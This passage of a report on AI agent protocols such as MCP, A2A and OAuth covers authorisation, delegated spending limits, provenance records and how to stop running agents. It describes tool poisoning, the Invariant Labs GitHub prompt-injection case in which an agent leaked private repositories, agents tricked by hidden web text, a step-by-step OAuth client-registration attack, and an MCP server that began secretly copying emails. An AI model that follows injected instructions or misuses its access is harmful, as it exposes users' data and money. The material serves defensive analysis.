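Rivalry among the companies provides some protection. Anthropic can't easily tilt MCP towards its own models while people from OpenAI and AWS are among the core maintainers, since their employers could withdraw support. OpenAI and Anthropic also jointly developed MCP Apps, the extension for interactive pages. But rivalry mostly protects the companies from one another. If none of them gains from a feature, such as a reliable way for the traveller to cancel, competition gives them no reason to build it.

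Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. *Input* legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by a decision have a say in it, *output* legitimacy on whether the decision serves them well, and *throughput* legitimacy on whether the decision-making process is transparent and accountable. Bucknall and colleagues judge MCP only on input and throughput. They accept that a concentrated structure might produce better security, but warn that people may not trust even good results from a process they can't question.

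Some improvements would barely slow MCP's development. MCP could copy PyTorch's removal rule without delaying releases, because the rule doesn't affect routine work. It could also promise to answer every serious security proposal publicly, with reasons, within a fixed time. MCP already bars a core maintainer from settling a dispute within a working group if they share an employer with one of the parties, and it could apply the same rule to decisions about security reports. Electing every leader would be riskier, since a company could encourage hundreds of its employees to become contributors and vote.

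### What governments can do

Governments can influence how people use a protocol without controlling it. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published advice for organisations that adopt MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed, and that its loose specification leaves too much to implementers. Most of the recommendations rely on ordinary measures, such as running servers in isolation, that a company can adopt without waiting for MCP's maintainers. The advice is voluntary, so it will mainly help organisations that already take security seriously.

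The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen to bring people together. In early 2026 it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support secure agents that can work with one another. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative's first steps were a request for information about securing agents, a concept paper on their identity and authorisation, and listening sessions on obstacles to adopting AI, including in finance. In October, Bucknall and colleagues still listed only the request and the concept paper as its output. NIST used both documents to gather opinions, not to set a standard.

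NIST's work could still matter if it influences government purchasing. Pillsbury expects that the resulting standards may influence what government buyers require and what financial supervisors look for. Purchasing rules failed to establish OSI when GOSIP required products that were late and expensive, but a government could require features that suppliers can already deliver. For example, it might buy only agent software that runs local servers in isolation and lets an administrator approve each one. A supplier that built these features for a government would probably include them in its ordinary product too.

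Governments gain less influence by joining the AAIF. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported that government agencies and national laboratories had recently joined. Government bodies can join free as associates, but without a vote. Governments might achieve more by funding work, as ARPA did when it paid researchers to put TCP/IP into free software. A grant could pay people to write manifests for abandoned but popular servers, or to build the optional check that MCP's kits lack.

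Legislators could also change who pays for a bad decision. A customer whose computer an attacker takes over can't get compensation from a policy page that leaves protection to application developers. A law could make companies that sell agent software liable if they leave such a weakness open after a warning. This would give them a reason to isolate local servers themselves or press MCP's maintainers for a safer default. The law would need to exempt volunteers who publish free code, because many of them could not take that risk and would stop maintaining tools that other people depend on.

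## Can a protocol limit what an agent may do?

A protocol can limit an agent's authority if it puts the limit in a form that software can check. MCP does this with the OAuth standard, which works well for controlling which program may use which service. OAuth works less well for a limit such as "one hotel, €450, one hour", which the trip to Lisbon needs.

### How OAuth works

Before OAuth, a traveller who wanted an assistant to read an online calendar had to give it the calendar password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) points out that the assistant had to store the password and could do anything the traveller could do. It adds that the traveller could cut the assistant off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

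OAuth gives the assistant a token of its own instead. The program that wants access is called the client. An authorisation server issues the token, and a resource server accepts it. If the calendar company runs both servers, the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant opens the authorisation server's login page in the traveller's browser. The request includes the assistant's client ID, the scope it wants, such as "calendar.read", and a return address.
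2. The traveller logs in on that page, so the assistant never sees the password, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The resource server checks it and returns the traveller's free dates.

Whoever receives the code in step 3 may be able to obtain the token, so the return address has to be right. PKCE makes a stolen code less useful by adding a random secret that the thief doesn't know. The assistant generates the secret, sends only its hash in step 1, and reveals the secret itself in step 4.

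The scope is a list of words chosen by each authorisation server. One company's "calendar.read" may be another's "cal:view". The standard doesn't define a word for an amount of money or the name of a hotel.

### The editor who withdrew

In OAuth 1.0, the client signed its requests. The IETF group that wrote OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on HTTPS to keep tokens secret. As a result, most OAuth 2.0 tokens work for whoever holds them. The group also added many options to suit different kinds of software.

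Eran Hammer, who had led the OAuth effort for over five years, resigned as editor in June 2012 and took their name off the specification. Hammer called the result "WS-* bad" in the opening of a public explanation, reproduced on the blog Financial Cryptography, referring to the web service standards whose many options had kept compliant products from connecting. Hammer judged version 2.0 more complex, less interoperable and less secure than version 1.0, in a passage quoted on the forum WebmasterWorld (2012). Hammer also predicted major security failures within a couple of years, according to excerpts in Sporny's *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (2012), but still expected wide adoption for lack of alternatives, according to Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*.

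Others were calmer. On the IETF's mailing list, Tschofenig (2012) replied that an editor had left after losing an argument about security design, which also happens in other groups. *Oauth2 dead* (Bray, 2012) pointed to the many people already using Google's services from many kinds of software.

The standard largely supports Hammer's view on interoperability. It warns that it is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations", and it leaves client registration and server discovery to later work. The group had argued over that warning in January 2012, when one member thought it was overstated. Hunt (2012), an engineer at Oracle, replied that "fuzzy interoperability" was the nature of such services for now and that they had other benefits.

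In *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API*, Parecki (2015) agreed that most implementations did not interoperate, but found them similar enough that developers had few new concepts to learn. Parecki's checklist of open choices includes how long a token lasts, whether the return address must match exactly, and whether users can refuse some of the requested scopes. A developer who connects an app to five services can fill in a registration form and make a small adjustment for each, but an agent may meet an unfamiliar server when nobody is available to do this.

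Hammer was right about adoption and mostly right about interoperability. The security record is poor, though the missing signatures may not be the main reason. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 OAuth providers in 2022 and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among the providers that supported PKCE, 43% let an attacker get around it. A protection is of little use if a server supports it but doesn't require it. That problem is closer to Hammer's complaint about options than to his complaint about signatures.

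### How an agent introduces itself to an MCP server

The first version of MCP had no authentication requirements. In March 2025 the maintainers added OAuth for servers that agents reach over a network. Authorisation was optional, but operators who included it had to follow OAuth 2.1, a draft revision with stricter rules. Model Context Protocol (2025) also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an assistant register with a new server without anyone filling in a form. The assistant sends its name and return address, and the server replies with a client ID.

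A criminal can use the same convenience:

1. The criminal registers a client called "Trip Assistant" with a return address at crook.example.
2. The criminal sends the traveller a link to the server's genuine login page.
3. The traveller logs in and approves what looks like a familiar program.
4. The server sends the code to crook.example, and the criminal exchanges it for a token.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the criminal started the login and therefore knows the secret.

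Zhou and colleagues tested how many servers allowed such attacks. They started with two search engines that index internet-connected machines and narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Possible MCP servers | 28,715 |
| Confirmed as live | 7,973 |
| Using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertising dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Suitable for a full test | 119 |

The researchers logged in to the 119 servers with their own accounts while a program inspected the traffic and altered some of the requests. They checked every suspected flaw by hand and did not take over anyone else's account. All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Of these, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration, and 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant.

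The 96.6% figure covers only servers with dynamic registration, so it can't be applied to MCP servers in general. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. They found that 3,233 of the live servers, about 41%, offered their tools without any authentication, which is a more useful result for the wider population. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

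Since 114 of 119 servers have the same flaw, the registration method is probably at fault as well as the developers. A server that lets unknown software register has little basis for telling a good return address from a bad one. It could accept only addresses on an approved list, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but that would exclude some of the new agents that dynamic registration was meant to admit.

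In November 2025 MCP's maintainers made a different method the preferred one. The assistant's developer publishes a small file, and the file's web address becomes the client ID:

```
https://assistant.example/client.json

{ "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Trip Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"] }
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorisation server to check that the client ID in the file matches the file's address, and that the file lists the return address in the request. The criminal can't add crook.example to a file on someone else's website. As with web certificates, these checks show control of a domain but not honesty. The criminal can still publish a file at crook.example that uses the name "Trip Assistant", and a traveller who looks only at the name may approve it.

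The maintainers kept dynamic registration as a fallback for older software. That is reasonable for compatibility, but any server that still offers it without restricting return addresses remains open to the attack. A criminal can choose the old method even if every honest assistant uses the new one. The operator has to turn off the fallback to get the full benefit, and then the old clients can no longer register.

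### The July 2026 changes

The July 2026 revision marked dynamic registration as obsolete but did not remove it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists two new protections against mix-ups. An assistant may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a code issued by another server. If a login response names its issuer, the assistant must now check the name before using the code. It must also keep its registered credentials for each server separate.

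The first check is weaker than it could be. Authorisation servers "should" name themselves but don't have to, so a response with no name still passes. The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to make clients reject such responses in a future version. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that ordinary OAuth services have used all of these ideas for years. That is a good sign because engineers already know where these methods fail, which was not true of FIPA's agent language when it appeared.

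Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as the login software company WorkOS (2026) notes. Even when operators use it, the tokens can grant more access than necessary. Under MCP's November 2025 rules, an assistant should request the scopes the server specifies. If the server doesn't specify any, the assistant requests every scope on the server's public list. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose assistant can't judge which permissions a job requires. They intend the list to cover only basic functions, but if an operator lists every scope, the assistant will request them all.

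Permissions also tend to build up. When a token is too narrow for a task, the server can name the missing scope and the assistant can ask for a wider token. The July revision clarifies that the assistant should keep its earlier scopes when it asks. An assistant that reads a calendar and later adds an event will then hold both permissions for the rest of the job, even if it never needs to add another event.

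### Giving the hotel agent part of the budget

Suppose the traveller lets the assistant spend €900 on the whole trip before tomorrow evening, and the payment company issues a token for that amount. The hotel agent needs only enough authority to make one payment of up to €450 to Hotel Aurora within the next hour.

The assistant's easiest option is to pass on its own token. The hotel agent could then spend the entire €900 at any shop until tomorrow evening, and might leave nothing for the flight agent.

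MCP prevents a related mistake but not this one. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a server to check that a token was meant for it and forbids it to pass tokens on to other services. But the assistant's token was meant for the payment server, and the hotel agent will present it there. Unless the token is tied to the assistant's own key, the payment server can't distinguish the hotel agent from the assistant. In 2023 the IETF standardised an optional way to tie tokens to keys, which restores some of the protection OAuth lost when it gave up signatures.

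Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, lets the assistant obtain a smaller token:

1. The assistant sends its €900 token to the authorisation server and asks for one restricted to Hotel Aurora, €450 and one hour.
2. The authorisation server checks that the new limits fall within the old ones and issues the token.
3. The assistant gives the new token to the hotel agent.
4. The hotel agent presents it with a charge of €420. The payment server checks the payee, the amount and the time, and accepts.

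The new token might contain this:

```
{ "holder": "hotel-agent",
  "payee": "Hotel Aurora",
  "max_amount": 450, "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "16:00",
  "taken_from": "trip-budget-900" }
```

The field names are made up, because no standard defines them for hotel bookings. OAuth has an optional format for structured limits like these, but each industry has to define its own fields. Two payment companies could both support token exchange and still write "€450" differently.

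With the other approach, attenuated credentials, the assistant adds the limits itself and doesn't need to contact the authorisation server. Researchers at Google described a well-known version, called macaroons, in 2014. It uses a hash that depends on a secret key as well as on the text:

```
s0 = hash(company's secret, "trip budget 900 EUR")
s1 = hash(s0, "only Hotel Aurora")
s2 = hash(s1, "at most 450 EUR")
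s3 = hash(s2, "before 16:00")
```

The payment company gives the assistant s0. The assistant computes s1, s2 and s3, then sends the hotel agent the four pieces of text and s3, but not the earlier values. The hotel agent can add another limit for an agent of its own, but it can't remove "before 16:00", because that would require s2, which it can't compute from s3. The payment company knows the secret, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has removed a limit.

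Neither approach limits total spending by itself. The assistant could create ten €450 tokens, each within the €900 limit, which together would allow €4,500 of spending. The payment server therefore has to keep a running total and refuse any charge that would take it over the original budget. This is simple when one company handles all the payments, but if the flight and the hotel use different payment companies, each would need to know what the other had already charged.

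Zhou and colleagues note that the OpenID Foundation lists how to narrow permissions as agents delegate to other agents along a chain as one of the unresolved problems.

### What AP2 adds and what A2A leaves open

AP2, the add-on for agent payments, takes a different route for purchases. Instead of relying only on a token from the payment company, the traveller signs a statement of what they have agreed to, called a mandate. AP2's first release, in September 2025, had three kinds:

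- An *intent mandate* sets out conditions in advance, for when the traveller won't be there to approve the purchase.
- A *cart mandate* covers one exact purchase. The hotel signs an offer of a double room for €420, and the traveller signs the same offer.
- A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the traveller was present.

The cart mandate is the strongest of these. If anybody raises the price to €520 after the traveller signs, the signature no longer matches. But the traveller has to be available to sign, and much of the appeal of an agent is that it can work while its user is asleep.

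The intent mandate covers that case less well. In Saboo and Overholt's restaurant example, the owner's mandate had no field for the spending limit, so the limit could only go in the plain-language description, like the €450 limit in the assistant's message to the hotel agent. Before AP2's advance mandates can replace a well-scoped token, AP2 needs an amount field that every payment company checks.

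A2A leaves more to implementers. The hotel's Agent Card lists the kind of credential a caller needs, but the assistant has to obtain it outside the protocol, and the hotel agent's operator decides what it allows. The hotel agent can pause a task to request more authorisation, but A2A doesn't require the request to be narrow. The designers had some reason for this, since a bank and a restaurant guide need very different rules. As a result, two agents can both follow A2A correctly even if only one of them enforces a spending limit.

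### A deceived agent with a valid token

A perfectly scoped token doesn't help the hotel agent understand what the traveller wants. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying Hotel Aurora a non-refundable deposit of €450, the payment passes every check because the payee, amount and time are all within the token's limits. Security researchers call the tricked agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

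Bucknall and colleagues conclude that authorisation is essential for MCP but unlikely to be sufficient, largely for this reason. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. In tool poisoning, attackers hide instructions for the model in a tool's description. The survey doesn't show how often agents follow these instructions.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. The researchers posted a malicious request on a public project. The agent read the request while doing its normal work, fetched information from the user's private projects, and published it publicly. The agent's access token was genuine, but it covered all of the user's projects.

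The usual reply is that narrow scopes cap the loss. The GitHub case supports this, because a token for the public project alone would not have given access to the private ones. In the trip, the smaller token cuts the worst possible loss from €900 to €450. This is a large benefit for a fairly simple measure, and it doesn't depend on the model getting better at spotting tricks.

The cap applies to each token separately, so if the same web page deceives the hotel agents of 1,000 travellers, the total loss could be €450,000. Information also has no equivalent of a spending limit. An agent whose token lets it read a calendar for five minutes may be able to copy ten years of appointments. Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading private files and sending messages to strangers, can also be dangerous together. To protect information, it is probably safer not to give the same agent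 both of those permissions, even if each is narrow.

Narrow scopes also require more of the user's attention. If the trip needs a dozen separate approvals, the traveller will start to click through them without reading them. It would be better to ask once for a clear overall budget and let software divide it among the agents.

### When a gateway can't translate the limit

Convergence makes scoping easier to fix and to check. Because MCP's servers share one set of authorisation rules, the maintainers could replace the preferred registration method for all of them in one new version. Convergence also spreads mistakes. Of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 46% advertised dynamic registration. But even if every agent used MCP with OAuth, each server would choose its own scope names. Travel and payment companies agreeing on a few fields would help more with the traveller's €450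 limit than agreement on a single protocol.

Most of the damage from fragmentation occurs at gateways. A gateway that can't translate a spending limit can drop the limit or refuse the request, but sometimes it can instead keep the powerful token itself and forward only charges that stay under €450. This preserves the limit but makes the gateway a target. If it serves 10,000 travellers with €900 budgets, anyone who breaks into it controls up to €9 million.

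Protections already get lost between connections, even without translation between protocols. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 sent the user to a second service for another login. Twelve of those 81 required PKCE on the first login but left it out of the second, although both logins used OAuth.

OAuth's rules make it more likely that a limit will be lost silently. Hardt's text requires an authorisation server to ignore any parameter in a login request that it doesn't recognise. If the assistant adds "max_amount=450", a server that doesn't support that parameter will ignore it and may issue a token with no limit. The reply can include the scope the assistant received, but it has no standard place to report that the server ignored the amount.

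Whoever issues an X.509 certificate, the kind used in HTTPS, can mark an extra condition as critical, and software that doesn't understand a critical condition must reject the certificate. An agent protocol could treat spending limits the same way. Some bookings would fail at first because a company's software didn't recognize the limit, which would give the company a reason to add support for it.

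## Can a protocol show who asked for an action and who carried it out?

Existing standards can usually show which domain's software sent a request. They are much worse at showing whom the software was acting for, especially after a request has passed through several companies. If the traveller disputes the hotel booking, the payment company needs to know which software sent the charge, who owns that software, whom it was acting for, and what happened between the traveller's request and the payment, but no current mechanism shows all four.

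### What each mechanism proves

A signed Agent Card describes the agent that will receive a request. Before signing, A2A software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that everyone checks the signature against identical text. The signature helps against an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which a criminal copies a trusted card and changes only the address that requests go to. But the criminal can sign the altered copy with a different key, so the assistant still has to know which key is the hotel company's. The Agentic AI Foundation calls signed cards "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the operator writes the card and no third party checks its claims.

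Web Bot Auth works in the other direction and identifies the software that sends a request. The IETF draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adds a signature and a web address to each request. In simplified form, the assistant's search for a room might look like this:

```
GET /rooms?from=05-04&to=05-07
Signature-Agent:  https://assistant.example
Signature-Input:  host, path; created 14:02; expires 14:03; key 7f3a
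Signature:        (the signature itself)
```

The hotel's server fetches the list of keys that assistant.example publishes and checks the signature against key 7f3a. If it matches, someone who holds one of that site's keys signed the request. Meunier and Major add that a match doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature may not protect the whole message either. The draft requires only a signature over the host name or the full web address, so a payment request could meet the minimum with the amount unsigned.

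Workload identity is a more precise way to identify the software. A workload is a running program, and the IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) works on credentials for programs that operate across several systems. In SPIFFE, a widely used scheme, a service on the hotel company's network inspects a program before issuing it a credential. The service might check which user account the program runs under and whether its files match an approved version. The credential expires soon, and the program gets a new one by passing the inspection again.

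*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods and OAuth to agents instead of inventing new protocols. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft. According to Otsuka and colleagues, Block already runs this combination of standards in production, so the combination is further along than most proposals for agents. But an approved program can still do the wrong thing after it receives its credential.

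With OAuth token exchange, the assistant can obtain a token that identifies the traveller in one field and the assistant in another. The calendar company can then tell whether the traveller or the assistant changed an appointment. Many organisations don't record even this much. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. Agents that share a key all appear under the same name in the log.

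Task and context numbers help connect records. In A2A, an optional context number can group the hotel booking's task with the flight's. The payment tool is called through MCP, however, and its log may contain neither number. At the Vienna session on agent protocols, Brian Trammell noted that companies already pass such tracking numbers between their own programs, but that this doesn't work in open environments. Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what a context number means and let A2A use the definition (IETF). Anyone can copy these numbers, so they can help an investigator find a record but can't prove who wrote it.

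| Mechanism | Which software? | Who owns it? | On whose behalf? | What happened on the way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Describes the receiving agent | Only if the client already knows whose key it is | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | A holder of a key published at a web address | At most, the domain | No | Only which signers handled the request |
| Workload identity | A particular running program | The organisation that issued the credential | No | No |
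| OAuth token naming user and agent | The agent named in the token | No | Yes, for one step | No |
| Task and context numbers | No | No | No | Links records if every agent keeps the numbers |

### The Lisbon booking as a chain of signatures

To answer all four questions, each party could sign what it passes on and include a hash of the record it received. No deployed standard has a format for this, but the content might be:

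```
1  traveller signs:        assistant may book a hotel in Lisbon,
                           4 to 7 May, 450 EUR at most
2  assistant signs:        hotel-agent may book a double room,
                           4 to 7 May, 450 EUR at most; hash of 1
3  hotel agent signs:      charge 420 EUR for 4 to 7 June; hash of 2
4  payment company signs:  paid 420 EUR at 15:42; hash of 3
```

The traveller arrives on 4 May and finds that the booking is for June. The records show that the month changed at step 3. The hotel company can't claim that the assistant asked for June, because record 3 contains the hash of record 2, which has the May dates. No one can replace record 2 unnoticed, because the new version's hash wouldn't match the one in record 3.

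If the mistake were already in record 2, the company behind the assistant would have to answer for it. If it were in record 1, the traveller would have signed the wrong month, but that wouldn't settle who was at fault, because the assistant probably wrote the text that the traveller approved, perhaps on a small screen. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that human approvals in general have this limit. A signature can establish which text the approver was asked to accept, but it doesn't prove what the person understood.

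The chain also doesn't show why the hotel agent wrote June. The agent may have misread the request, followed instructions hidden in a web page or had a dishonest operator. The traveller can probably get a refund without knowing the cause, but the hotel company needs to know it to prevent another mistake.

Now suppose the hotel agent doesn't sign. The assistant can still produce record 2 but can't prove that the hotel agent received it, so the hotel company can claim that the request was for June. The payment company can look up which credential requested the charge, but its evidence is a log that it controls. A court or a card network may accept that log but can't check it independently.

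If the assistant is the one that doesn't sign, nothing connects the traveller's permission to this particular hotel agent, which might have got a copy of record 1 from someone else. A signature from the hotel agent would show only that it handled the record. Meunier and Major give a similar example in which an agent uses a remote browser and both sign the request. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded the agent's request, but not that the agent authorised it to. A mailing list's signature on a forwarded email has the same limitation.

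Incomplete chains will be common at first. If each agent has an independent 80% chance of signing, a chain through three agents will be complete about 51% of the time (0.8^3). A payment company that insisted on complete chains would turn away about half of the sales made through such chains. It could instead start by recording the gaps and reporting them to the operators, as DMARC's reporting mode does for email.

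Reece lists what a format for such chains would need. Each step may narrow the authority but never widen it, and no intermediate agent may change the person for whom the chain acts. The receiving company should be able to check this without contacting the company where the chain began, partly because contacting it on every call would let it track everything its customers' agents do. Each participant must also keep a record that can be matched with the others, since no company sees the whole chain. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) confirms that no standard defines a portable audit trail of this kind, although several dozen individual drafts now cover some part of agent identity or delegation.

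The assistant can bypass even a perfect chain of records if it can also pay with a card number saved in the traveller's browser. Reece accepts this limit and leaves it to whoever builds the system to block such routes.

### Agent identifiers and lasting owners

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposed a broader system before most of these drafts existed. It has three parts:

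- *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognises, as a number plate and a vehicle registry link a car to its driver.
- *Certification* lets someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data.
- An *agent ID* identifies one instance of an agent, meaning one user's copy with its own history and tools, and can carry the other two kinds of information.

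Unlike an OAuth token, an agent ID could connect activity across different services. Suppose a fraudster's agent divides a scam among five sub-agents, each doing something that looks harmless. If all five carry the ID of the agent that created them, investigators can see the whole scheme. A careful fraudster would leave the ID out, so IDs would help mainly on services that refuse agents without one.

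The value of a certificate depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A study they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a certificate. Certificate authorities for websites have a simple fact to test, namely who controls a domain. A claim like "handles private data well" is much harder to test, and certificates for it are easier to sell.

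Later proposals tie an agent's identity to its model or software. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran, and its prototype uses the program as the identity. Otsuka and colleagues propose putting a hash of the model and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would expose a secret substitution, but it would also give the hotel agent a new identity with every model update, and the old and new versions would need some other link to the hotel company.

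At the Vienna session, Naveed Ihsanullah observed that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. The proposed charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials are meant for running software and don't name a lasting owner. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the work would cover ownership for legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested (IETF).

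It is hard to prove who did what if a dispute arises three months after the Lisbon trip. The hotel agent's credential expired on the afternoon of the booking. The company has since replaced its signing key, and Meunier and Major advise publishing only the keys in current use, so the old signature no longer matches any key on the company's website. The company may even have sold its domain, aurora.example, to someone who had nothing to do with the booking.

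Two additions would fix most of this. Each signed record could name a legal entity, for example by its company registration number, and someone other than the signer could keep dated copies of the old public keys. Without those dates, someone who stole an old key could sign a record today and backdate it. Neither addition would settle who is liable. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a court would have to apply existing contract and consumer law, which would be easier if it knew whom to summon.

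### Tools that change after people trust them

Provenance matters for tools as well as requests. The unofficial Postmark server that Bucknall and colleagues describe began copying users' emails only after 15 versions. A signature on each version would not have exposed the change, because the same developer could have validly signed all of them.

A registry could have helped earlier by showing that the publisher was not Postmark. It might require an "unofficial" label on any server that uses Postmark's name unless the publisher controls Postmark's domain. Some users would have ignored the label, and unofficial tools are often good. A2A has no standard registry, so Ghumare expects operators to build or buy their own index. For bots that sign web requests, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which operators declare their identity, purpose, expected request rate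 and keys. That would make entries easier to compare, but a dishonest operator could still give false information.

A public log of tool releases would have a better chance of catching the change. It could work like Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that exposes false web certificates:

1. The developer submits a hash of each new version, along with the source code or a link to it.
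2. The log returns a signed timestamp.
3. The agent's software refuses to install a version without a timestamp.
4. Monitors compare each version with the previous one and raise an alert when, for example, an email tool starts sending data to a new address.

The fourth step matters most, and people can't do it by hand. Bucknall and colleagues report an earlier count that found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026. If each server released one version a month and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 140,000 hours a year, or about 80 full-time jobs. Automated scans could do most of the reviewing but would miss some well-hidden changes. Finding such a change late would still be useful, because the log would show exactly which versions to remove.

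Logs are less useful for tools that run on someone else's computer. The payment company could log its tool's name and description, and a monitor would detect any change to the description. But the tool's code could still change without anyone outside the company seeing it. A log of Agent Cards would have similar limits, although it could alert the hotel company to a lookalike card under its name.

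Individual bookings should not go into a public log, because it would permanently show where each traveller stayed. The log could hold only a hash of each record combined with a long random number, so that nobody could recover the booking by hashing every likely combination of hotel and date. The traveller could later give the record and the random number to a court, which could confirm that the record existed on the day in question.

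### Privacy, small developers and signed misconduct

An ID that stays with an agent everywhere also makes its user easier to track. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose valuable targets. They suggest a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The hotel would then know that a real, reachable person was behind the booking, but would learn who it was only if something went wrong.

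This is a good compromise for purchases, but the intermediary would know a great deal, and somebody would have to decide who may ask it for that information. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce what it needs to reveal by letting an agent prove a statement, such as "my user has a valid credential", without disclosing the credential. Tying a request to a person is hard to justify when an agent is only reading public web pages. Meunier and Major advise using keys that represent a company or a role, and their protocol doesn't authenticate users.

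Small developers worry instead that websites will start to block every agent they don't recognise. A developer needs only a domain, a key and a short file to sign requests, but getting recognised is harder. The draft's two editors work at Cloudflare and Google, and if large companies like these keep the lists of welcome agents, a student's new agent may stay off them for a long time. Meunier and Major try to prevent the worst version of this by treating a missing signature as no evidence about the sender and giving websites no grounds to penalise unsigned requests. That is the right principle, but email's history suggests that large operators won't follow it for long once most traffic is signed. It would be fairer to give unknown agents a low request limit that rises as they behave well.

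A signature proves where a request came from, but not that the sender behaves well. An agent with a bad record can switch to a new web address, and Web Bot Auth is not designed to prevent this. But knowing the origin makes it possible to block a domain, sue a company or claim on its insurance. Users may read "verified" as "safe", so a browser or assistant that displays the result of a check should state what it checked, for example "sent by aurora.example".

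### What needs a common format

A single format is most needed for the parts that strangers have to read later, such as the signed record of the traveller's request, which the hotel agent, the payment company and perhaps a court all have to understand. When the assistant contacts the hotel agent, only the hotel agent has to recognise the assistant's credential. The two could therefore use SPIFFE, Web Bot Auth or an ordinary login, and the hotel agent could use something different with the payment company.

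Suppose there were two equally popular formats for delegation records and each agent supported only one, chosen at random. Three agents in a row would all use the same format only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a gateway would have to translate the record and also pass on the original so that others could still check the signatures.

The common part needs only the person or company at the start of the chain, the permission and its limits, the legal owner of each agent, a time, and a hash of the previous record. A shared meaning for the context number would help find the related logs. Services also need shared terms for permissions, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so that software can tell whether a later permission is narrower than an earlier one. Amounts and dates are the easiest to begin with.

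There can still be several registries, identity providers, certifiers and logs, and there probably should be. The web has many certificate authorities and several logs, all using the same formats, so browsers can drop a bad one without replacing the whole system. With several registries, a small developer turned away by one could apply to another.

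## Can a protocol stop an agent that is already running?

A protocol can carry a request to stop, but it can't force a program to comply. It can do more to limit what the program can do. If the services an agent depends on reject its credentials, the agent may keep running, but it can no longer pay for or book anything through them. Notice that the credentials have been withdrawn must reach those services first, and the web spent more than two decades working on that problem with certificates.

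### Four ways to stop an agent

| Way to stop it | Who has to act | Works without the agent's cooperation? | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to cancel a task | The agent doing the task | No | Work the agent has delegated to others |
| Revocation of credentials | The issuer, and every service that accepts the credential | Yes, once those services know | The program itself, and anything it can do without the credential |
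| Shutdown by the host | Whoever runs the computer | Yes | Tasks on other companies' computers |
| Refusal by counterparties | Payment companies, websites and other agents | Yes, at each one that refuses | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

Even shutting down a host would not stop the whole trip to Lisbon, because no single host runs all of it. The traveller can close the assistant, but the hotel agent runs on another company's computers. MCP's long-running tasks are also meant to outlast a crash. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* advises an agent's software to save its task numbers so that it can pick up the work after a restart. If the hotel company switched off its agent in the middle of a payment task, the task could still finish on the payment company's server.

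A cancellation request is the weakest of the four but the tidiest, because it lets the hotel agent release a room it is holding. A sensible system would ask the agent to stop, wait perhaps 30 seconds, and then revoke its token whether or not it has answered.

### Cancelling a task in A2A and MCP

A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, but repeating the request has no extra effect, so an assistant that gets no reply can safely send it again. It may get a "task not found" error if the hotel agent has already deleted the cancelled task. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's own A2A service, adds that a client should expect no further updates after a cancellation "if supported". A failed connection could also stop the updates, so the assistant should ask for the task's state.

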